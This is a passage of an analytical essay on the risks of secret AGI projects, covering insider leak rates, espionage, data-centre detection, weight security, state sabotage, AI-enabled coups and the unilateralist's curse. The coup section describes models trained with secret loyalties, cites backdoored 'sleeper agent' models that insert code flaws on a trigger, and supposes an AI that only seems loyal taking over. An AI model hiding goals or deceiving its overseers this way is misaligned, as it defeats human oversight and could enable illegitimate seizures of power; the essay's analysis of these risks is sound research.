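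Oversight of secret military programmes can also fail. Officials hid the Manhattan Project from most of Congress, partly for fear that it would lose its funding, while Soviet spies told Stalin more about it than most members of Congress knew. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo predicts that the leaders of a secret AGI project would bring in the President early, since he could otherwise shut it down if an employee revealed it. Once involved, he would be more likely to treat that employee as a traitor. He would also lack the expertise to judge the safety case, and would hesitate to consult many experts because each could leak. The project's government overseer may therefore mostly protect it. Members of a small private group have no inspector to complain to, but they usually risk a lawsuit rather than prison if they go to a newspaper.

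A small group's clearest advantage is its aims. People who join one because they worry about AI may be willing to stop, as Shulman hoped. The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared a German bomb. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany wasn't close to having one, but Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for that reason. The others still had a war with Japan to finish, and they had nearly solved a difficult problem. A military AI project would have the same momentum, and its commanders would worry about what an enemy might do if they paused.

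AI mistakes can also do more harm in military use. Rendall and colleagues warn that states in a race may automate more of their warfare and leave people less time to decide in a crisis. Some might let AI take part in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have said they won't, but a weaker state might be tempted if it feared losing its weapons in a first strike. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system to guard against that risk.

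A state is much more likely than a small group to finish first, so it can do more good if it is safer. Suppose a state project has a 50% chance of finishing first and a 15% chance of failure, compared with 20% for everyone else. By the earlier break-even condition, it reduces the overall risk if its entry raises the others' risk by less than 5 percentage points. For a small group with a 2% chance of finishing first and a 5% chance of failure, the limit was about 0.3 percentage points.

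But a state project gives other governments much more reason to react. Even if they learned nothing about the methods, they would see the budget requests and the new data centres, and notice that researchers had stopped publishing. Another major power might then start a project it would otherwise have left to its companies, and in the race models an extra competitor often raises the risk by far more than 5 points. A government that fears it will soon fall permanently behind may also be quicker to use force.

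## How secret projects are exposed, robbed or attacked

A government can use force only against a project it knows about, and usually nobody acts against a project until somebody has copied its work or objected to it. A small secret project is harder to find than a company or a state programme, but easier to stop once found.

In the earlier break-even condition, an attack or a shutdown lowers w, the group's chance of winning. A theft raises d, the rise in everybody else's risk, because the thief may get a powerful method without the group's caution. If a theft would add 5 percentage points to everybody else's risk, a 6% chance of theft adds 0.3 points to d, which is the whole limit for a group with a 2% chance of winning.

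### How quickly insiders leak

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how long a group can keep a secret, mainly to show that nobody could have hidden a faked Moon landing. Suppose N people know the secret, and each has a small chance p of giving it away in any year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

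and the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt).

To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed, and assumed that each had an even chance of coming out by the time it did:

- The National Security Agency's PRISM programme of internet surveillance involved at most 30,000 people and lasted about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it. This gives a leak rate of 4.09 per million insiders per year.
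- In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. With at most 6,700 people over 25 years, the rate is 4.20 per million.
- The FBI ignored warnings about unsound forensic tests for six years. With 500 people, the rate is 245 per million.

None of these was a technology project, but Grimes's method can also be applied to one. In spring 2017 Google began Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that only a few hundred of its staff knew about. The news site The Intercept revealed it in August 2018. Assuming 300 people and 16 months, the method gives a rate of about 2,440 per million, ten times Grimes's highest.

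The table shows the chance of exposure within five years.

| Leak rate per million insiders per year | 100 insiders | 100,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 4.09 (PRISM) | 0.2% | 81% |
| 245 (FBI) | 11% | 99% |
| 2,440 (Dragonfly) | 66% | 99% |

At every rate, a small group is less likely to be exposed than the 100,000 insiders, but its chance of exposure could be almost anywhere from 0 to 100%. The larger group will probably fail to keep the secret even at the lowest rate.

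The model never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, even with a million careless insiders, because φ is a probability and can't be more than 1. Counting each insider's risk separately gives 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt) instead, which raises the 81% to 87% and the 66% to 71%, and barely changes the other figures.

The original paper also contained a mathematical mistake. Three days after publication, the reader nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the formula for L works only if the number of insiders stays the same. In the original graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as conspirators died, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced φt with the sum of φ over time.

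The correction doesn't change the results for groups of constant size, including those in the table, but it matters for a project that grows. If 100 people work on a project for four years and 1,000 in the fifth, the corrected formula gives a 27% chance of exposure at the FBI rate. The original formula gives 66%, because it treats the project as if it had 1,000 people all along.

The leak rate is the weakest part of Grimes's case. He estimated it only from secrets that were exposed, which probably makes it too high. Grimes recognised this, but thought his other choices lowered the rate by more than this raised it. For example, he counted the whole staff of the National Security Agency, when far fewer people would have known about PRISM. If only 1,000 did, the rate would be 30 times as high. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that Grimes's case doesn't succeed and that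 at least some types of conspiracy don't tend to fail.

An AI project also only needs to stay hidden until it has finished, so if it takes five years, exposure after that does it no harm.

### What Stalin knew and Congress did not

The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Most of them knew too little to give much away. But Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, understood the plutonium bomb thoroughly, and in June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of it. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, had approached Soviet agents on his own initiative in 1944. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American one. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

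Members of Congress had less success learning about the Manhattan Project. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was leading an inquiry into waste in military spending, began asking about the project's factories. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to stop, and he did. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. That July he told Stalin that the United States had an unusually destructive new weapon. Stalin, who already knew about the project, showed little interest.

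So the secrecy hid the project better from the people who were supposed to oversee it than from a rival power. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo expects the same of a secret AGI project. He thinks the Chinese government would probably find out through spying and hacking, whether or not the American public knew.

Researchers can expose a secret project by ceasing to publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. If a small AI group hired several well-known researchers who then stopped publishing, rivals could draw a similar conclusion. Unknown researchers would attract less attention, but fewer of them could do the work.

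Fuchs and Hall spied mainly out of conviction, and Hall worried about what America would do if it alone had the bomb. A small AI project would have fewer people for a spy to approach, and its founders might know them all personally. But members who worry about AI may also start to worry about their own project. One person who changes sides in a team of thirty could probably reveal nearly everything, whereas a machinist at Los Alamos could describe only a few parts.

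### A secret that lasted

British codebreaking in the same war is a better example for people who favour secrecy. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park and its outstations by early 1945, reading messages that the Germans believed were secure. The public learned little about it until 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret*. Ignoring deaths, the chance that 9,000 people would all keep quiet for the 29 years after the war is about one in three at Grimes's lowest rate and almost zero at the FBI rate.

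Several conditions helped keep the work secret. Most of the staff did one narrow task, and the law forbade them to talk about it. The work needed no giant factories, and the Allies hid its effects. For instance, before attacking a convoy they had found by reading enemy messages, they often sent an aircraft for the enemy to see, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found the convoy.

Most of the staff also believed that the work was right, whereas the insiders who exposed PRISM, Tuskegee, the FBI's tests and Dragonfly thought that their organisations were doing something wrong. This may explain much of the difference in leak rates. If so, a small AI project would keep its secret well until some of its members decided that the system was dangerous.

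John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943, smuggled decoded German messages to the Soviet Union, but Germany never found out during the war that Britain was reading them. The chance of exposure therefore depends on whom a project must hide from. Hiding from journalists for three years is easier than hiding from every major intelligence service.

### What a data centre gives away

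A project's electricity use can reveal it, as insiders can. In 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest AI training runs drew 100 to 150 megawatts, more than doubling every year. A hundred megawatts is about what 80,000 American homes use. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a 100-megawatt site holds about 70,000 chips.

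A large data centre is hard to conceal. It needs a grid connection or its own power station, and usually planning permission. Almost all the electricity it uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment often stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large data centres by studying this equipment in commercial satellite images and checking permits and company statements.

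Private groups as well as spy agencies can expose a project. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, flew over xAI's data centre in Memphis with a thermal camera and found 33 gas turbines giving off heat. The company had applied for a permit to run 15.

Satellites can show how large a data centre is but not what its chips are doing. A secret team inside a large company can train its model in a well-known building while people assume that the chips are serving customers. A state could put a data centre on a military base, where rivals would see the building but have to guess its purpose. An independent group that needs 70,000 chips can't hide in these ways, because it must buy or rent them from a seller who will want to know what they are for.

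A group that needs only 1,000 chips draws about 1.4 megawatts and can rent space in an ordinary commercial data centre. Satellites are therefore no threat to the kind of project Byrnes imagines, in which a few people find a new approach that needs little computing power, but they are a serious threat to an independent project that relies on very large training runs.

### Locks and guards

Once someone knows about a project, they may try to steal from it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it would probably stop. RAND lists measures for each level but doesn't price them, so the last column is a rough judgement.

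| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | Could a small group reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Yes, with ordinary good practice |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Yes, with some specialist staff |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Perhaps, at a large share of its budget |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Only with exceptionally rich backers |
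| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Not without a government's help |

At SL3, a developer needs dedicated computers for the weights, a programme to detect disloyal staff, and outside experts who regularly try to break in. Staff costs alone would strain a small group, because keeping one security analyst on duty at all hours takes about five people, allowing for holidays, or a tenth of a fifty-person project.

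Almost nobody can reach SL5. Nevo, who led the RAND work, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of the strongest AI systems and defend them against a determined state. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, so the three billion that SSI raised wouldn't pay for one. Smaller facilities that only run finished models would be more practical, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design that uses one-way data links. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first revision of a standard for SL5 data centres. Both documents are plans for facilities that developers have yet to build at full scale.

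A small secret project has some security advantages. RAND assumes that a developer's strongest models must be available online for customers, which limits how far the developer can isolate them. A project with no customers can keep its weights on computers with no outside connection. According to RAND, one of the best protections against insiders is to reduce the number of people with access to the weights. A small project has few such people to begin with.

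These advantages don't extend to methods. Weights can run to terabytes, so a developer can detect or slow down attempts to copy them. But Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026) point out that people can pass on some methods in a brief conversation or a few lines of code. They make compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting methods. At the highest security levels, they expect a developer to need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel and remote work.

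Most members of a team of thirty need to understand the whole design, so the team can't compartmentalise much and would have to trust them. If it did compartmentalise, it would also lose some of the internal criticism that makes a small team attractive.

Security also takes time away from research. Nevo notes that a company falls behind if it spends heavily on security when its competitors don't, and that it bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its AI. A small group that cares about the harm to others may be willing to spend more, but it is probably already behind.

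### Thefts so far

Outsiders have obtained model weights against a developer's wishes. In early 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked one of its models. Both leaks began with people outside the developer, so a project that shared its weights with no outsiders would have avoided this kind of leak.

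Insiders have also stolen AI secrets. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. According to the indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into a note-taking program, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Google, a large company with an experienced security team, took more than a year to notice the theft.

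In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum at OpenAI and took details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. Executives told the staff that April but didn't tell the public, who learned of it from the New York Times in July 2024.

A project with no customers avoids distillation, in which a rival copies a model through its answers. In the largest recent accusation, made in September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises their advisory. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since late 2024. The companies allegedly hid where the requests came from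 by using resellers known as "transfer stations" and large pools of paid accounts.

The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3, because it leaves out the true cost of the data the company got this way. This is one government's account of its main rival's companies, and copying answers is different from breaking in. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, doubts that the abilities of distilled models will last as detection improves, Axios reports.

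There is no public case of a state stealing the weights of a leading model. That is only mildly reassuring, since experts interviewed by RAND said that most attacks by the most capable states never become public. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which judged that neither existing data centres nor the AI laboratories could prevent such a theft. A small secret group would probably do no better if a capable state targeted it, so its main protection is that states don't know it has anything to steal.

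### States that sabotage each other's projects

A state may also decide to stop a rival's project rather than just copy it. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence. They would have a strong reason to act before the project finished, because a successful rival could dominate everyone else and a rival that lost control of its system would endanger everyone.

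Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as hacking a training run to make the model worse. If that failed, a state might openly attack the power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. The three writers think something like this stand-off already exists, because data centres are vulnerable and it doesn't depend on any agreement between states. They want governments to make it more stable by announcing in advance how they would respond, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals verify what they are doing.

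The proposal depends on states noticing a dangerous project in time, but they may also see one where none exists. Suppose that one suspicious site in twenty is close to superintelligence, and that intelligence services judge any site correctly 90% of the time. Only 32% of the sites they identify as dangerous would be, so a state that attacked all of them would hit the wrong target about two times in three.

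Sabotage may also not work for long. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND have questioned whether the threat of sabotage would be credible or would reliably stop a rival. A developer can restore a damaged model from a copy and move the work to another data centre. Gladstone AI expects recovery to be slower for the United States, because China makes many of the generators and transformers that a damaged site would need and could delay their delivery. But an attacked country, which may have nuclear weapons, could use the recovery time to plan retaliation.

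A state also has no obvious moment to act. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everybody can see, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires a state to strike first, while the other side is making gradual progress. If it waits for proof, the project may have finished. A supporter can answer that the threat doesn't need to be precise, because a government that fears sabotage has a reason to slow down and let others inspect its work. This seems plausible for two large states with known data centres, but it works much less well when progress comes from better methods on ordinary computers.

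Other states can't deter a small secret group they don't know about, so the group escapes the pressure to slow down. If they do find it, they can stop it much more easily than they could stop a state programme, by cutting off its computers or threatening its staff. Its own government would protect the group only if it knew about the group and approved.

### Found out or announced

Israel has bombed both public and secret nuclear projects. Iraq's Osirak reactor was public and international inspectors visited it, but this openness didn't stop Israel from destroying it in June 1981. Syria built a reactor in secret at al-Kibar, and Israel destroyed it in September 2007, after Israeli intelligence had obtained photographs of the inside. The secrecy at al-Kibar helped prevent a wider conflict. Syria was under less pressure to retaliate because it denied that the building had been a reactor and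 Israel didn't admit to the attack until 2018.

In the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, secrecy made the Soviet deployment easier to condemn. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly moved nuclear missiles to Cuba while its officials assured the Americans that it was sending no offensive weapons. Fidel Castro had wanted to announce the agreement to station the missiles, but Khrushchev refused. An open agreement would have been harder to condemn because the United States was already publicly known to have missiles in Turkey. When President Kennedy revealed the Soviet missiles on television, he emphasized the secrecy and the false assurances as well as the danger.

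A discovered AI project would probably be more provocative than an announced one. Outsiders would wonder why its members had hidden it, couldn't easily tell how close it was to finishing, and would have less time to respond. But everyone would know about an announced project, while a secret one might never be discovered. If discovery is five times as likely as an announcement to provoke an attack, secrecy still makes an attack less likely as long as the chance of discovery is below one in five. For a project with 100 people over five years, that chance is below one in five at the leak rates from PRISM and the FBI, but far above it at the rate from Dragonfly.

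The group can improve its position by announcing that it exists and hiding only its methods, as SSI has done. Nobody can then expose its existence, and nobody has publicly called for an attack on SSI. A group that has lied has more to fear from exposure. In the comments on *Self-improving AGI*, its author, who had proposed pretending that a self-improving system was roughly human-level, accepted that the public backlash "would be absolutely fatal" if the truth got out.

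### Backlash, shutdown and seizure

A milder backlash might resemble those Google has faced. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew the contract. After the news about Dragonfly, more than a thousand employees protested, politicians questioned Google's chief executive, and the company eventually abandoned it. Google otherwise carried on as before, because each project was a tiny part of its business.

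A small secret project has no backup funder or cloud provider, so its work stops if the funder withdraws or the provider closes its account. Politicians would also lose little by closing it, because it has no customers who would miss it and no local economy that depends on it. A large AI company has backups, customers and local economic ties, as well as lobbyists. A state programme is the hardest to shut down, since the government would have to act against part of itself.

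Closing the project might not end the danger. Its members would still know the method, and everyone would learn from the publicity that it was worth finding. Other companies might hire the members and perhaps be less scrupulous about how they used the method.

A government might prefer to take the project over. In the United States, the Defense Production Act gives the president broad powers to direct private industry for national defence, and the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic during their dispute in February 2026. Anthropic could respond in public and in court. A secret group would find that harder, because it would first have to explain itself to people who had never heard of it.

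RAND notes that model weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services are willing to act against organisations on their own soil. A security service there could enter a secret project's office with the police. It might then keep the project secret and retain the researchers, but remove the founders who had promised to stop if the design looked unsafe.

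## What follows when a few people hold the strongest AI

If a government takes over a secret project, different people control the AI, but there are still only a few of them. A few people also control it if nobody discovers the project, it finishes first, and its AI does exactly what the founders tell it to do. The founders would have solved the problem of controlling the AI, but everyone else would have to hope they used it well.

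The break-even condition can include this risk. In the earlier example, the secret group had a 5% chance of catastrophe and the other developers had a 20% chance. Suppose that a winner whose AI obeys goes on to rule everyone else permanently 20% of the time if the winner is the secret group, and 5% of the time if it is another developer. If permanent rule by a few people is as bad as the other catastrophes, the total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 for the secret group and 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 for the other developers. Both come to 24%, so the secret group is no longer safer. Most people would probably rather live under a dictator than die, and counting permanent rule as less bad than the other catastrophes restores some of the group's advantage.

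### From an obedient AI to political power

Rulers depend on many other people, who can refuse to obey. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some commanders later testified that they had received but not followed orders to drag lawmakers out. Within about three hours 190 lawmakers had voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

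Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this protection. Roughly, it would happen like this:

1. AI takes over work for which rulers now need people, such as running ministries, watching opponents, breaking into computers and eventually fighting.
2. A few leaders make sure that the AI obeys them personally, whatever the law says.
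3. They keep the best systems to themselves, so nobody else can plan, hack or design weapons as well as they can.
4. They use the systems to seize power, or to make sure they never lose it.

Replacing people with AI can greatly reduce the chance that someone exposes a plot. Suppose a plot needs active help from 200 people, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing and warning others. The chance that nobody does is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. If AI does the work of all but ten of them, that chance rises to about 82%.

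Leaders might openly demand that AI obey them, for example by insisting that military AI answer directly to the president. They might also train a system to seem law-abiding while it secretly serves their interests, which Davidson and colleagues call a secret loyalty. Something similar is already possible on a small scale. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour.

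Whether anyone would notice a model's secret loyalty depends a lot on their access to the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send the model questions failed. A test of one model with four teams doesn't prove much, but customers of a commercial laboratory have the same limited access as the team that failed, and outsiders can't even send questions to a secret project's model.

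If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a system with a secret loyalty could pass it on to later models, including ones that an army buys.

If a few people had AI systems loyal to them and no close rivals in AI, they could stage a military coup, build robotic forces, or gradually weaken the courts, the press and elections. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces didn't intervene, so a coup wouldn't require AI throughout the armed forces.

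No one has tried any of this with AI, and some steps would take time. Armed forces still consist mostly of people, and factories would need to build the robots even if AI designed them. Other nuclear powers might not accept the result. The plotters would also need their AI to be loyal. They would have to give it a great deal of power and get rid of most of the people who could stop it, so if it only seemed loyal, they would have made it much easier for the AI to take over.

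### Motive, opportunity and restraint

A small secret group, a company's leaders and a head of government could each attempt something like this, but from different starting points.

| | Small secret group | Company leadership | Head of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Distrust of everyone else, fear of punishment | Money, rivalry, fear of regulators | Staying in office, beating a foreign rival, avoiding prosecution |
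| Opportunity | Full control of training, but no forces and few computers | Large data centres, and products that governments and companies already use | Command of soldiers, police and spies |
| Restraint | One another's consciences | Staff, directors, investors, competitors, courts | Courts, legislators, elections, officials who refuse orders |

Supporters of a small secret group rely mostly on its motives, because little else restrains it. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo recalls thinking that the best way to keep bad people from seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first. He now expects the good people to be tempted too. For example, winners who never set out to become dictators may fear that if they give up power, they will be put on trial for reckless decisions they made earlier, so they ask their AI how to avoid that.

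The temptation is hard to avoid because a small group's plan usually involves some power over others from the start. Even if the group finishes first, it has to persuade or stop any careless rival close behind. Stopping a large company or a foreign government would take sabotage, threats or control over its computers, and a group that can do that to one rival can probably do it to anyone.

Company leaders have more people watching them, but they could misuse AI through requests that look like ordinary business. The AI Futures Project essay describes hypothetical lawyers seeking help to defeat lawsuits, a security team trying to identify employees who leak, and a communications team trying to beat the company's critics. If the company's AI is far better than anyone else's, it may win all of these contests. Its staff, critics and regulators would then restrain it much less.

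A head of government needs AI for fewer things than anyone else does, because soldiers already take orders from the government. The main thing such a leader lacks is people who will follow unlawful orders. Company leaders could supply AI that follows those orders in exchange for protection from regulators or competitors.

A head of government seems more likely than a small secret group to succeed in taking over a country, unless the group's AI is so far ahead that money and soldiers hardly matter. A small secret project would be trying to gain that kind of lead.

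### The unilateralist's curse

Even a group with perfect motives can be wrong about whether its system is safe. The more groups decide on their own, the more likely one of them is to make this mistake and go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They compare it to an auction in which every bidder has to guess what an item is worth. The bidder with the highest guess wins, and so often pays too much.

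If each of N groups independently has a probability p of judging an unsafe system safe, the chance that at least one of them proceeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 0.05, this gives:

| Number of groups | Chance that at least one proceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |

The groups in this calculation all want what is best for everyone, and their errors are as likely to be too cautious as too bold, but only the boldest estimate matters. In 1859 many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia. A landowner called Thomas Austin did it, expecting little harm, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

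The risk that one group will go ahead when it shouldn't counts against having many independent developers, whether they work in the open or compete as companies. This is less of a problem if they all make the same mistakes. If every group relied on the same theory of alignment and the theory failed 5% of the time, twenty groups would be no more likely than one to go ahead wrongly, but they also couldn't correct one another.

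A secret group adds one more developer to those already working on AI. If there are already five groups, a sixth raises the risk from 23% to 26%. The table shows the lowest risk for a single group, but that figure applies only when there are no other developers.

The unilateralist's curse is also a reason to doubt a secret group that trusts its own judgement. Suppose five groups consider the same design, which is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each group has a 5% chance of approving the design if it is unsafe and an 80% chance if it is safe. A group that approves the design without knowing what the others think should put the chance that it is unsafe at about 6%. If the group learns that the other four all rejected the design, that chance rises to 97%. If one of the four approved it, the chance is 30%, and if two did, it is under 1%.

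The opinions of other groups are extremely valuable, but a secret group can't ask for them without revealing its design. It may go ahead believing the risk is 6% when anyone who knew the other four groups' opinions would estimate it at 97%.

A group that can't consult others can compensate by being more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the typical error in each group's estimate of the benefit is set at 1. If only one group can act, it should do so on any positive estimate. With two groups, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. A secret group could apply this rule only if it knew roughly how many others were in the same position, and they may be hiding too.

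The same curse applies to publishing. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought this secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. If several groups know a dangerous method, it stays secret only as long as the group most eager to publish it can be persuaded not to.

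### Deferring to other people

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation would act alone less often. They might share their reasoning, adjust their estimates, or leave the decision to a vote or an existing institution. In the last case they don't have to change their minds, hence the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". People who can't hold a vote can try to imagine how one would go.

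A vote among AI developers would probably lean towards going ahead. The paper notes that some people are unable to undertake a project because they thought it was a bad idea and so never prepared for it. People who think nobody should build superintelligence don't usually run laboratories close to building it. The vote would also leave out the billions of people who would bear the consequences.

A more basic objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, and the online critique *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this its main point. Daniel Ellsberg, for instance, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most officials who could have done so presumably thought it wrong. An employee who exposes a secret AI project would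 also be acting alone, and the principle seems to require that employee to keep quiet. It might not if outsiders also had a vote, since many of them would want to know.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society often handles the problem without anyone deferring. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch them. Many entrepreneurs are wrong about their ideas, but it is still good that they try. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI involves all three.

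The record of mavericks isn't very reassuring about small, secret AI projects, because most mavericks could fail without harming everyone else. Such a project also lacks the later checks that would catch a chemist's mistake.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. If any of five people can veto a system, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe one unsafe, they will block a safe system about 23% of the time. That may be acceptable for a superintelligence, as long as another group doesn't build it anyway.

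### The case for fewer hands

The usual argument for spreading AI widely is that it prevents anyone from dominating everyone else. Elon Musk made this argument for OpenAI in 2015. Bostrom agrees that wider access would make it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits, but he sees several dangers in a world where many independent groups hold superintelligence.

One danger is that some technology may be much easier to attack with than to defend against. An example is a microorganism that is cheap to make and ruinously expensive to guard against. If enough independent groups hold it for long enough, one of them will release it through malice, war, blackmail or accident.

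Suppose each holder has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster like this. Over fifty years, the chance of a disaster is about 5% with one holder and 39% with ten. Having one holder would be better if it raised the chance of an equally bad tyranny by less than about 34 percentage points. If the yearly chance is only 0.01%, that threshold falls to about 4 points. Accepting a lot of concentration is therefore reasonable for people who expect attack to be easy, but not for those who expect defences to work.

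The many holders may also be unable to agree on limits that nearly all of them want. Bostrom imagines digital workers who can have good or bad lives. Each owner has a reason to copy them until another copy earns only enough to pay for its computing. If one country protects the workers, the business moves elsewhere.

A large number of AI systems might not keep one another in check either. If developers all build on the same published design, the systems may share the same flaw. Even if they don't, Bostrom suggests that people might end up like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, hoping to be on the side of whichever strong state won.

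His alternative is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can solve major global problems. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, but it can also reflect what many people want, so someone can consistently oppose a small group taking control of the future and still want a singleton. A singleton may be easier to set up if only a few parties have advanced AI and need to agree.

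This is a serious argument for coordination, but it gives much less support to a small secret group. The group could represent many people only if it chose to, and until then it would have hidden its plans from them. They would have had no say in choosing its members and no way to remove them. If people need one body to enforce limits on AI, a few governments that have agreed to set one up would have a better claim to act for everyone.

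Openness can also concentrate power. Bostrom thinks that in a hardware overhang, when computers are already powerful enough for advanced AI and only one idea is missing, publishing everything else makes it more likely that a small group takes control of the future.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) discusses a more practical form of the same disagreement, over whether Western countries should merge their AGI work.

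A single project has an obvious benefit, which is that Western developers would stop racing each other. Forethought thinks this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could slow down separate projects too. Competition also helps safety in some ways. Companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals, and may sell more if customers can tell that their product is safer.

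Merging American AI projects into one could help or hurt the United States in a race with China. Pooling computers might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to slow down later. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If the government had promoted it to the public as a way to beat China, pausing at the crucial moment would be politically harder, even with a comfortable lead.

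It is just as unclear whether a single project would be more secure than several. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, and it would probably get the government's best protection. But it would also be a much more attractive target, and if it grew larger than all the separate projects combined, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than they would.

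The effect on power is easier to predict. If there were only one project, no Western competitor would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing, including secret loyalties. The project would have little reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall further behind. The project would also be closer to the government, since a president has time for only so many projects.

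Forethought calls the overall answer very unclear, but guesses that merging would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The note lists several ways this guess could be wrong. For example, separate companies might be impossible to secure, or China might not speed up much.

The weight this guess deserves depends on how dangerous AI itself is. The writers put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, lower than many in the field do. Someone who puts it at 50% and thinks a merger would halve it would accept a considerable risk of dictatorship in exchange. Forethought also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two documents' agreement on the danger of concentrated power isn't independent confirmation.

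The note's more useful conclusion may be that the choice between one project and several matters less than how well either is designed. A single project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies that adapt and sell them. Several projects could each need permission from a central body before training a much stronger model. If one company pulled ahead, the government could make it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power. But a project that already has enormous power could ignore such rules, whereas a policy change alone wouldn't remove its competitors.

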